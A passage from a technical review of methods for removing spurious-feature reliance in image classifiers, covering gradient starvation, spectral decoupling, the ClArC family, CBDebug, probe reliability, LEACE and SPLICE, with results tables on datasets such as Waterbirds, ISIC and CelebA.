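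*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a study of features that occur with different frequency within a class. The frequent feature reduces the gradient available for the rarer one, which the network then learns more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strength. Their main theorem concerns a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training, with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. If $\rho_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

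$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(\rho_1^2)} < 0$$

When a network is trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, making the strong feature stronger lowers the final response to the weak one. This result describes the end point of training, not its speed. A real network may therefore not reach the ideal head described above, in which $s$ has no effect on the weight given to $c$.

Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect with points in a plane. When a straight line can't separate the two classes, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. They then shift the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes by a narrow gap. The network now ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation don't change this.

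Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores in place of large weights:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \hat y\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat y$ is the list of scores for the training images. Because training now penalizes confident answers, the strong feature can't reduce the gradients to almost nothing, and the network keeps learning from the other features. The developer doesn't have to specify which feature is spurious.

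The test used digits coloured red or green, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

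In a follow-up test on images with a colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, so the new network still used colour as a sign of the class. But it had also learned the shapes of the digits and was less confident about colour, so it usually classified by shape when the two disagreed.

Spectral decoupling thus does the reverse of a projection edit, adding a valid feature and leaving the spurious one in place. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the situation to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. In their view, following the arrows is harmful only because the network can then find the best moves without learning chess.

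On the celebrity photographs, a version of the method raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains required settings that developers may not be able to find. The digit experiment used the test environment for tuning, which Pezeshki and colleagues say is not generally valid. The photograph experiment had four settings, tuned separately for each class.

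### Adding the artifact and then training

If a model learns its prediction strategy from the task loss, blocking the spurious feature should change that strategy if the model is then trained, but not otherwise. A-ClArC is an early method that combines blocking with training. It gives every activation the value typical of images with the artifact, whereas P-ClArC uses the value typical of images without it.

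In the example, this means fixing $s$ at 1. The classifier then assigns every image to class 1 and gets the images of class $-1$ badly wrong, with an average gradient factor of 0.86. This is why Delzer and Bender say that A-ClArC always needs fine-tuning. Without training, A-ClArC would make the network worse, but the head learns from the errors it creates. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen, as in RR-ClArC.

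Anders and colleagues first tested the idea on coloured digits by changing the images themselves. They took networks trained with the colour on a fifth of one class and continued training them with the same colour on a fifth of every class. Afterwards, all the networks did about as well on fully coloured test images as on ordinary ones, including those that had previously scored about 10%. This training showed the networks other digits in the same colour, so it resembles the rebalancing methods as much as an edit.

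In the ImageNet tests, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the network for each artifact, one with A-ClArC and the other, as a control, on the unchanged images with the same settings. One artifact was a watermark in Chinese characters on pictures of cartons. The A-ClArC network was clearly more accurate than the control on watermarked images. In the example they show, the control came to rely more on the watermark and less on the cartons, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

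A-ClArC had little effect on some other artifacts, such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but adding that watermark barely affected the control network either.

A second series of experiments added the concept direction to hidden activations at half strength for a random half of the training images. Accuracy was level with the control on unaltered images and far higher on images with the added direction, but the second test is circular because training and testing used the same direction.

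The heatmaps give more direct evidence of a new strategy. In a jigsaw picture of a panda, importance shifted from the outlines of the puzzle pieces to the panda's head. In a mountain-bike picture, it shifted from the border to the bike and rider. Each example is a single image, though, and the method failed for one artifact, a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas. Anders and colleagues suspect that the concept direction hadn't captured the pattern well enough.

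Concept ablation fine-tuning adapts the approach to language models. It removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning so that the model learns to do the task without them.

### Removal alone and removal with retraining

A-ClArC and P-ClArC use different anchor values, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It uses PIP-Net and the post-hoc concept bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, two kinds of network that classify through a layer of readable concepts. PIP-Net's concepts are typical image patches that it learns from the training data.

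Six graduate students looked at the concepts and marked the spurious ones, which Enouen and Galhotra then removed. Their own retraining method, CBDebug, continues as follows:

1. Record how active each removed concept is in each training image.
2. Shuffle the class labels, which breaks any link between the classes and those concepts.
3. Train a small classifier to tell real pairs of label and concept activity from shuffled ones. If it gives an image a probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the image receives the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$.
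4. Mix pictures of the removed concepts into the images with low weights, and keep their labels.
5. Retrain the network on the weighted images.

Images that contradict the bias receive high weights. In one Waterbirds session, waterbirds on land had an average weight of 7.1, compared with 0.6 for waterbirds on water.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the version of MetaShift used here, the task is to classify pictures as cats or dogs, and the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

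| Network and dataset | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, so many useful ones remained. The post-hoc bottleneck used only 10 to 30 and had probably relied on the background instead of valid concepts. In terms of the example, PIP-Net had some weight on $c$ and the bottleneck had very little.

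The results vary a lot between sessions. On Waterbirds with the post-hoc bottleneck, the standard deviation was about 16 points for both removal and CBDebug. The 38-point gap between them is large by comparison, but the 2.3-point gap for PIP-Net on MetaShift could be due to chance.

Removal can also leave the threshold in the wrong place, as a bad anchor value does. In another test, a language model, rather than the students, marked the spurious concepts. On the celebrity photographs, removing those concepts lowered the bottleneck's average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two hair colours. Losing useful information would not by itself push accuracy that far below chance. A likely cause is that the threshold now assigned most faces to the rarer class, blond, although Enouen and Galhotra don't test this. CBDebug's average accuracy was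 68.7%, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%.

The column for ordinary retraining shows that it did worse than removal alone for PIP-Net. For the bottleneck, it mostly repaired the damage from removal, with a modest gain over the original on Waterbirds and none on MetaShift. These results conflict with the simple account given so far, in which the errors should return once the spurious concepts are gone, and training on the task loss should then lead the network to use valid features. The advantage of CBDebug must therefore come largely from the changed training data.

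### When training finds another spurious feature

Ordinary retraining seems to have helped so little because the task loss trained the network to use the next most helpful concepts in the bottleneck, some of which were just as spurious. For waterbirds, the original network's most important concepts included "harbor" and "lake", and after removal and retraining they included "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". On MetaShift, the network used "bedroom" instead of "bookcase" as a sign of a cat.

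To see how much harm this does, suppose the extractor in the worked example also encodes a second spurious feature $r$, which equals $y$ in 90% of the training images and $-y$ in the rest, independently of $c$ and $s$ within each class. The biased head gave $r$ no weight because $s$ already predicted the class so well. A developer who knows only about $s$ holds $s$ at 0.

| After fixing $s$ at 0 | $r$ agrees with the class | $r$ disagrees | Mean of the two |
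|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights kept | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Head refitted on the training images | 98% | 46% | 72% |

The refitted head scores 93% on images like those in training, far higher than the edited head. But it scores lower than the edited head on average when the two kinds of image count equally, and much lower when $r$ disagrees with the class. In this case, the edited head avoids the problem because an edit cannot change the other weights.

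The protection is only partial, because editing can increase a second spurious feature's influence on the answers even though it doesn't increase that feature's weight. If the old head had given $r$ a weight of 0.2, $r$ would have made little difference while $s$ was in use. After the edit, accuracy would be 92% where $r$ agrees and 50% where it disagrees.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Li, Evtimov and colleagues argue that this is a general problem, and that methods which reduce reliance on one spurious feature tend to increase reliance on others. To study it, they built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. Each picture combines a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, and both contradict it in only 0.25%.

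They measure the loss of accuracy separately for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images with both, so it can hide that a correction makes the classifier rely less on one feature but more on the other.

They also studied ImageNet, using the carton watermark that Anders and colleagues had found two years earlier. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also tested a network trained on images with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture, and the results are mixed evidence for their claim. With the watermark, this network's accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more. But its accuracy over all classes fell by 17.3 points, compared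 with 26.7, which suggests that it relied on the watermark less. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the 12-point difference is six images.

Li and colleagues compared methods that all change the training in some way, and they did not test a projection edit. Their results therefore give reason for caution about retraining, but don't show how often an edit has the same side effect.

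One reply is to treat all the known spurious features together. Li and colleagues propose altering the training images differently for each feature, such as changing the texture for one and adding a watermark for another. They report that this reduces reliance on several features without increasing reliance on the rest. The developer has to know the kinds of feature in advance. Li and colleagues defend this requirement by citing a theoretical result that no method can remove spurious features without some prior assumption.

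CBDebug's image weights can also act on features that nobody marked. If the weights remove the correlation between the classes and "lake", they also remove most of the correlation with "water", since the two usually appear together. This fits Enouen and Galhotra's observation on Waterbirds that bird features such as "orange wings" and "duck-like body" replaced the background features.

The same reasoning suggests that reweighting will fail when a second spurious feature is unrelated to the one being balanced. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are unrelated within each class. Images weighted to balance the backgrounds would still show the object that matches their class 95% of the time, and the network could learn to use it. The celebrity photographs may also contain spurious features that reweighting doesn't balance. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for dark hair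 were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house".

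## Whether a concept direction captures only the bias

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both depend on the concept direction $v$. A poor estimate of $v$ spoils either correction, but the damage depends on whether the head's weights can still change.

### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

The direction $v$ usually comes from a linear classifier that accurately separates activations with the feature from those without it, but the classifier's weight vector does not necessarily point from one set to the other.

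For example, suppose a layer produces two numbers. A band-aid adds 2 to the first. The brightness of the photograph, $n$, adds the same amount to both and has nothing to do with band-aids. If $t$ is 1 for an image with a band-aid and 0 for one without, the activation is

$$a = (2t + n,\; n)$$

Adding a band-aid moves the activation by $(2, 0)$, so $v$ should point along $(1, 0)$. But a classifier detects band-aids better with the weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and leaves $2t$. This vector is 45 degrees away from $(1, 0)$ because it gives weight to the second number, which band-aids don't affect.

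An estimate called the signal CAV, or pattern CAV, avoids this by using the covariance between activation and label:

$$v_{\text{signal}} = \sum_x \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t(x) - \bar t\,\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are averages over the images. In the example, the second number has no covariance with $t$, so the formula gives the direction $(1, 0)$. When every label is 0 or 1, this direction points from the average activation without the feature to the average activation with it.

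Resetting $(1, 0)$ removes all trace of the band-aid from the activation. If an edit resets $(1, -1)$ instead, it moves a band-aid image from $(2+n,\, n)$ to $(1+n,\, 1+n)$, which is the activation of a slightly brighter image without a band-aid. The band-aid therefore still affects any head that responds to brightness.

The penalty is more vulnerable to this error than the edit is. A linear head with weights $(k, k)$ has no slope along $(1, -1)$, so its penalty is zero, yet a band-aid raises its score by $2k$. Training can therefore increase $k$, while an edit leaves the remaining bias unchanged.

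Dreyer and colleagues measured how large the error is in practice. They added an artifact to each image, recorded the change in activation $\Delta a$, and computed the cosine between $v$ and the average change:

$$\bar s = \frac{v \cdot \overline{\Delta a}}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert \overline{\Delta a}\rVert}$$

The researchers compared concept directions in VGG-16 using brightened X-rays, photographs with a timestamp, and skin images with a message hidden in their pixel values. Signal directions scored over 90%, while directions from four kinds of regression-based classifier, including support vector machines, scored under 60%.

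Resetting $v$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - \bar s^2}$ of the average shift's length in place, so a considerable part can remain even when the direction is well aligned. An alignment of 90% leaves 44% of the length, and an alignment of 60% leaves 80%. The effect of the remainder depends on the head.

For all three artifacts, RR-ClArC also reached its highest accuracy on biased images when it used signal directions. Heatmaps would not have shown this difference, because every type of direction highlighted these artifacts about equally well.

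Directions for real artifacts are harder to isolate. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) computed a signal direction from real skin images with and without band-aids, then pasted band-aids onto clean images to see how the activations changed. The cosine between the direction and this change, averaged over single images, was 0.48 in VGG-16 and −0.08 in EfficientNet-B0, where the two were almost unrelated.

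Computing the direction from pairs of images that differ only in a pasted band-aid raised the two figures to 0.59 and 0.45. This comparison favours the pairs, since the test also used pasted band-aids. A drawback of using pairs is that the pasted object can cover a valid feature, such as a bird's beak.

### Probes that detect something else

A direction can also represent a different feature that tends to appear beside the intended one. The usual check is to test how accurately the linear classifier behind $v$, often called a probe, detects the feature in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a probe can pass this check without ever having seen the feature. For the concept "horse", their procedure is as follows:

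1. Train a probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to tell these 50 mistakes from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

They repeated this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50. The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained only on mistakes averaged 74%, where chance is 50%. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

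Part of that similarity follows from the procedure, because the second probe learns from images that the first one selected. In a separate, more convincing test, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for standard probes and from 80% to 54% for signal directions. Unnatural-looking composites may explain some of the drop, but the probes clearly relied heavily on the background.

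The signal formula therefore protects against noise that is unrelated to the feature, but not against a correlated feature. Adding more images of the same kind doesn't fix this. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the difference between the averages includes grass, and the one exception hardly changes it. A probe trained as a classifier can adjust its boundary to the exceptions, and its accuracy on random backgrounds improved with more data.

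Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that signal directions may suit bias correction because they include everything that correlates with the target. That would help if the other correlated features were spurious too. But the skin photographs with patches also show the lesion at a smaller scale, so a direction that includes scale could affect how the network processes the lesion itself.

### Collateral damage

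Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on unbiased images when the correction also removes valid information. It can occur even when $v$ exactly matches the artifact's average effect, because a valid feature may lie partly along the same direction.

A small overlap is enough if the network relies heavily on the bias. Let $u$ be the direction of a valid feature, with $u \cdot v = 0.2$. For a linear head with weights $w$, a projection edit changes the response to that feature from $w \cdot u$ to

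$$w \cdot u - (u \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$$

If the head responds to the bias with $w \cdot v = 10$ and to the valid feature with $w \cdot u = 3$, the edit lowers the second response from 3 to 1, which removes two thirds of the valid feature's influence.

A strong RR-ClArC penalty also drives $w \cdot v$ to zero, but the component of $u$ perpendicular to $v$ has 98% of the length of $u$, and training can raise the head's weight along that component. Entanglement therefore harms the edit more than it harms retraining.

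P-ClArC assumes that images without the artifact all have about the same value along $v$. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated bird images. They put a green box beside a third of the training birds of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1. In the trained ResNet-18, class 1 birds without a box also had high values along the green-box direction. The network had apparently encoded the box partly as a sign of class 1, so resetting the value along this direction pushed predictions for real class 1 birds towards class 0.

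There was similar overlap in skin images, where the direction for light reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for a diagnosis. In another version of FunnyBirds, with ten background objects that appeared only beside one class, the cosine between an object's direction and the average direction of a class reached 0.90 in EfficientNet-B0.

### Editing only the images that need it

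Bareeva and colleagues propose to limit the damage by leaving most images alone. Their method, R-ClArC (reactive ClArC), first runs the network normally. A condition then decides which artifacts, if any, to correct in this image. If there are none, the original answer stands. Otherwise the head runs again on the activation

$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z)$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions of the selected artifacts, and $z$ is the average activation of images without any of them. With a single direction of length one, the formula is the same as P-ClArC. With several directions, it resets them all at once, even if they are not perpendicular.

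The experiments used two conditions to trigger the correction, separately and together. The class condition holds when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact. The artifact condition holds when a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activation. The paper suggests heatmaps, clusters of known prediction strategies or a human expert as other triggers. The class condition resembles the class-specific penalty in RR-ClArC, except that it depends on the predicted class and changes no weights.

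The table gives accuracy on images without added artifacts for the green-box birds, and on ordinary images without known artifacts for the skin lesions. In the skin-lesion test, P-ClArC reset the directions for band-aids, ink marks and reflections together.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-box birds, ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 97.6% |
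| Green-box birds, VGG-16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 98.8% |
| Green-box birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

R-ClArC prevents nearly all the collateral damage, but so would a correction that was never applied. Accuracy on birds with a green box indicates whether R-ClArC also removes the bias. With both conditions, this accuracy stayed at 27.3% in VGG-16 but rose from 12.1% to 97.0% in ResNet-18.

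The ResNet-18 result is less impressive than it looks. The test set had 100 birds of each class and, judging by the percentages, 33 of the class 0 birds had a box. P-ClArC's scores of 40.1% without the box and 100% with it match those of a network that assigns every bird to class 0. R-ClArC applies the same edit when it detects a box, so it would probably misclassify a class 1 bird beside a green box, but the test set contained none.

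A harder test used skin images with a reflection added to every one, whatever the disease.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

The class condition improved all three networks by 8 to 28 points, while P-ClArC made two of them worse. For VGG-16, P-ClArC had the highest accuracy, but the class condition had a higher F1 score averaged over the diseases (32.1 compared with 24.3). P-ClArC therefore probably did well mainly on the common diseases.

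When the condition misses an artifact, the classifier's prediction for that image stays biased. Bareeva and colleagues give this as the reason R-ClArC sometimes did worse than P-ClArC. The reflection detector for VGG-16 was right on 93.4% of held-out images, but the artifact condition recovered only 7.5 points on images with added reflections. The detector may have missed many of these reflections, which were not in its training data.

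A false alarm exposes a clean image to the full damage of the edit. The class condition can cause false alarms systematically. In the green-box ResNet-18, it held whenever the network predicted class 1, the class the edit harmed, so accuracy on clean birds stayed at 40.1%. Only the artifact condition prevented this loss.

Even a condition that perfectly selected the images containing the artifact would leave the direction $v$ unchanged. Those images would still lose any valid information that lies along $v$, and they may come from the patients for whom the correction matters most.

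### What linear erasure guarantees

A single direction might also miss some of a band-aid's properties. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method for removing concepts from language models. It changes activations so that a linear classifier fitted to them with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy is guaranteed to predict the concept no better than one that ignores them.

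Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain the mathematics. The guarantee holds exactly when the changed activation has no covariance with the concept label. For centred activations, LEACE finds the matrix $P$ that achieves this with the smallest average change:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pa - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\,\Sigma_{at} = 0$$

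Here $\Sigma_{at}$ is the covariance between the activation $a$ and the label $t$. For a feature that is either present or absent, it is a single vector that points along the signal direction. Resetting that one direction is therefore enough to stop any linear classifier from detecting the feature, however many properties a band-aid has. P-ClArC with a signal direction has the same guarantee, at least for the images used to compute that direction.

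P-ClArC and LEACE differ in what they do with the rest of the activation. LEACE first rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally and independently, projects out the concept, and then reverses the rescaling. In the earlier example, P-ClArC turns $(2t + n,\, n)$ into $(0,\, n)$. LEACE gives $(n,\, n)$ apart from a constant, because it reconstructs the brightness in the first number from the second. A head with the weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts the second number from the first, so the brightness cancels only if both numbers contain it. Brightness had no effect on this head's score before the edit and still has none after LEACE, but after P-ClArC the score varies with it.

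Neither guarantee covers a head with several layers. Suppose a beige band-aid moves the activation by $(2, 1)$ and a blue one by $(2, -1)$, and both are equally common. The average shift is $(2, 0)$, so the edit resets only the first number. The second still rises by 1 for beige band-aids and falls by 1 for blue ones. A linear classifier has no average difference to use, but a head with a hidden layer can learn that a high or low second number indicates a band-aid.

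The penalty is again more vulnerable to such traces, since a head in training can learn to use them. If the head is linear, the two methods do not differ in this respect, because a penalty strong enough to make $w \cdot v$ zero along the signal direction leaves a score with no covariance with the band-aid, as the edit does.

Bareeva and colleagues also found that removing one direction may not be enough. In ResNet-18, P-ClArC reduced the green box's share of the heatmap only from 28.6% to 17.9%.

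Zero covariance is also weaker than independence from the artifact. If images with band-aids tend to show smaller lesions, a head could raise the benign score for a band-aid and lower it for a small lesion, so that the two effects cancel across the dataset and the score has no covariance with band-aids. Pasting a band-aid onto a photograph would still change the score.

### Removing a concept while keeping the task

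LEACE keeps the overall change small but takes no account of what the network is for. If the concept and the class are correlated, it may remove much of what the head needs. Holsteg and colleagues propose SPLICE, which adds a second constraint:

$$P\,\Sigma_{at} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{ay} = \Sigma_{ay}$$

The new condition preserves the covariance between the activation and the class label $y$. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE again uses the one that changes the activations least.

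They also prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if the developer then refits a linear head without regularisation. In the example, $(0,\, n)$ and $(n,\, n)$ contain the same information, so a new head can make the same predictions from either by using different weights. The choice of projection matters when the head stays frozen, as in a projection edit, or when the refitting penalises large weights, as last-layer retraining usually does.

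Most of the evidence comes from text. In one test, Holsteg and colleagues edited the last layer of language models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Before editing, Llama 2 7B's odds of "he" over "she" rose by a factor of 3.59 for each unit of a stereotype score and 15.71 for each unit of a factual score. All the edits reduced the stereotype factor to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factual factor fell to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. Preserving the covariance evidently does not preserve the model's behaviour, though here the change was in the desired direction.

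Their image experiment is only an illustration. They took 10,000 celebrity photographs in which smiling and wearing glasses usually went together, and removed smiling from the raw pixels. SPLICE darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them, which kept the two groups distinguishable. They did not measure a classifier's accuracy on the edited photographs.

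The second constraint can be a problem for a badly biased image classifier. If every image of one class has the spurious feature and no image of the other does, $\Sigma_{at}$ and $\Sigma_{ay}$ point the same way. No matrix can both remove and preserve that direction, and the theorem excludes this case. When the correlation is very strong but not perfect, a solution exists, but it may distort the activations considerably, because SPLICE puts the covariance ahead of keeping the change small. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network.

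### Which layer to correct

All these methods also require choosing a layer. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because they assumed it separates concepts best, but they acknowledge that another layer may be better.

High probe accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a layer. Accuracy tends to rise towards the end of a network, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers of ResNet-50 where moving along the "dog" direction did not particularly favour the dog breeds. They attribute this to poor alignment, since a probe can usually separate concepts well in late layers. If a developer can add the artifact to images, the alignment test is a better way to choose.

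Choosing a late layer also leaves fewer weights above it for RR-ClArC to retrain. An early layer leaves more, but it gives the head more non-linear steps with which to pick up traces of the bias outside $v$. This matters less for a projection edit because the head does not learn.

Either correction, at any layer, can be undone by training the layers below it. In the two-number example, suppose the developer penalises the slope along $(1, 0)$ but lets the extractor change. The extractor can then swap its outputs, making the activation $(n,\, 2t + n)$. A head with the weights $(0, 1)$ incurs no penalty and still uses the band-aid. The same swap can undo a projection edit if the lower layers are fine-tuned after the edit is inserted.

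RR-ClArC freezes the lower layers for this reason. If they have to change, recomputing $v$ during training would at least reveal the problem. Another option is to fix the direction in advance, as Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) did in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct colours, with an extra loss that pulled examples labelled "red" towards a chosen dimension. About 83 labels among 96,064 training examples were enough.

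Deleting that dimension removed red but damaged cyan just as badly. When an additional loss kept other colours out of the dimension during training, deleting it affected red and left cyan intact. So even when a concept's direction is known, something else can share it. Photographs are far more complex than single colours, and this method has to shape the network from the start of training, so it cannot repair one that is already trained.

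## Comparisons on artifacts added to one class

When Dreyer and colleagues presented RR-ClArC at the AAAI conference in 2024, they also published the first direct comparison of a projection edit with a penalty on hidden-layer gradients. It was the first only in this narrow sense, because *Reveal to Revise* (2023), by largely the same researchers, had already described a way to test several corrections. In its cycle, developers find an artifact, correct the network with RRR, contextual decomposition or a ClArC method, and test it again on images with the artifact added.

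### How the researchers set up the test

Dreyer and colleagues used three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) and four datasets, which makes twelve settings. For three of the datasets, they inserted an artifact into training images of a single class:

- In the Bone Age dataset of hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images of children aged 92 to 137 months. This moved every pixel value 30% of the way to white.
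- In the ISIC images, they hid a text message in 8% or 12.5% of the melanomas, depending on the network. The message overwrites the last two or three bits of each pixel value, which changes a value between 0 and 255 by at most 7.
- In ImageNet, they put a timestamp on half the pictures of tench and added the relabelled images described earlier.

The fourth dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that already contained the bias. Only 6% of the images of people with blond hair show a collar.

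For the first three datasets, every image in the biased test set contains the artifact. For CelebA, the biased test set consists of existing photographs with collars, so the clean and biased sets show different people, and accuracy can differ between them for reasons other than the collar.

Every network, including the uncorrected one, received ten passes of fine-tuning. P-ClArC needs no training, but Dreyer and colleagues applied it after ten ordinary passes to make the comparison fairer. Extra training alone therefore can't explain an advantage for RR-ClArC. However, P-ClArC's edit was not in place during those passes, so the network's head couldn't adapt to it.

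RR-ClArC had an advantage because Dreyer and colleagues tuned its penalty strength $\lambda$ on validation images but did not tune P-ClArC's layer or anchor value.

### Accuracy in the twelve settings

Each cell gives accuracy in percent on the clean test set, then on the biased one.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
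| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
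| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

P-ClArC raised accuracy on biased images in eight settings and lowered it in four. RR-ClArC raised it in all twelve, by 10 to 28 percentage points. RR-ClArC was also more accurate on these images than every other method, including A-ClArC and RRR, in every setting except VGG-16 on ImageNet, where it tied with P-ClArC for the highest accuracy.

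Some of these differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.7 points on ImageNet and up to 3.3 points on the photographs with collars. On those photographs, RRR came within two points of RR-ClArC with every network, so their order is uncertain. P-ClArC's loss of 3.3 points with EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA could also be due to chance.

The edit raised biased accuracy in seven of the nine settings with an inserted artifact, but in only one of the three with collars, the natural artifact.

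### Where the edit matched the penalty and where it failed

Editing had its best result with VGG-16 on Bone Age. P-ClArC raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 49.8% to 77.4%, compared with 77.7% for RR-ClArC, and neither method lowered accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC changed no weights, so almost all of RR-ClArC's gain was possible without further training. The network must already have learned a good way to estimate age, because 80% of the X-rays in the affected age group and all of those in the other four had normal brightness.

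The edit, P-ClArC, helped less with ResNet-18 on CelebA. It raised accuracy on photographs with collars from 58.3% to 64.4%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 75.3%. The share of the heatmap on the collar fell from 19.2% to 7.7% with P-ClArC and to 9.1% with RR-ClArC. By this measure, P-ClArC reduced the model's use of collars at least as much as RR-ClArC did, but it improved accuracy only about a third as much.

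Fine-tuning may have made the network rely more on hair, which would be a better strategy. It may also have made the network predict "blond" more often. That would correct mistakes on blond people with collars but cause new ones elsewhere, which fits the small drop in clean accuracy. The same pattern is stronger in EfficientNet-B0, which gained 19.3 points on the biased set and lost 4.6 on the clean one.

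With EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, the edit reduced clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% and biased accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%. It may have affected more than the artifact, because Dreyer and colleagues computed the concept direction from melanoma images alone. If that direction also encoded signs of melanoma, resetting it would have changed how the network scored the other seven types of lesion. Counts of the predicted classes would reveal such a shift, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

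A-ClArC used the same kind of concept direction at the same layer and reached 77.7% accuracy on clean images and 72.8% on biased ones in this setting. Across the twelve settings, it always raised biased accuracy and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 6.5 points. The direction alone therefore can't explain P-ClArC's failures. Unlike the edited head, A-ClArC's head could adapt to the changed activations during training.

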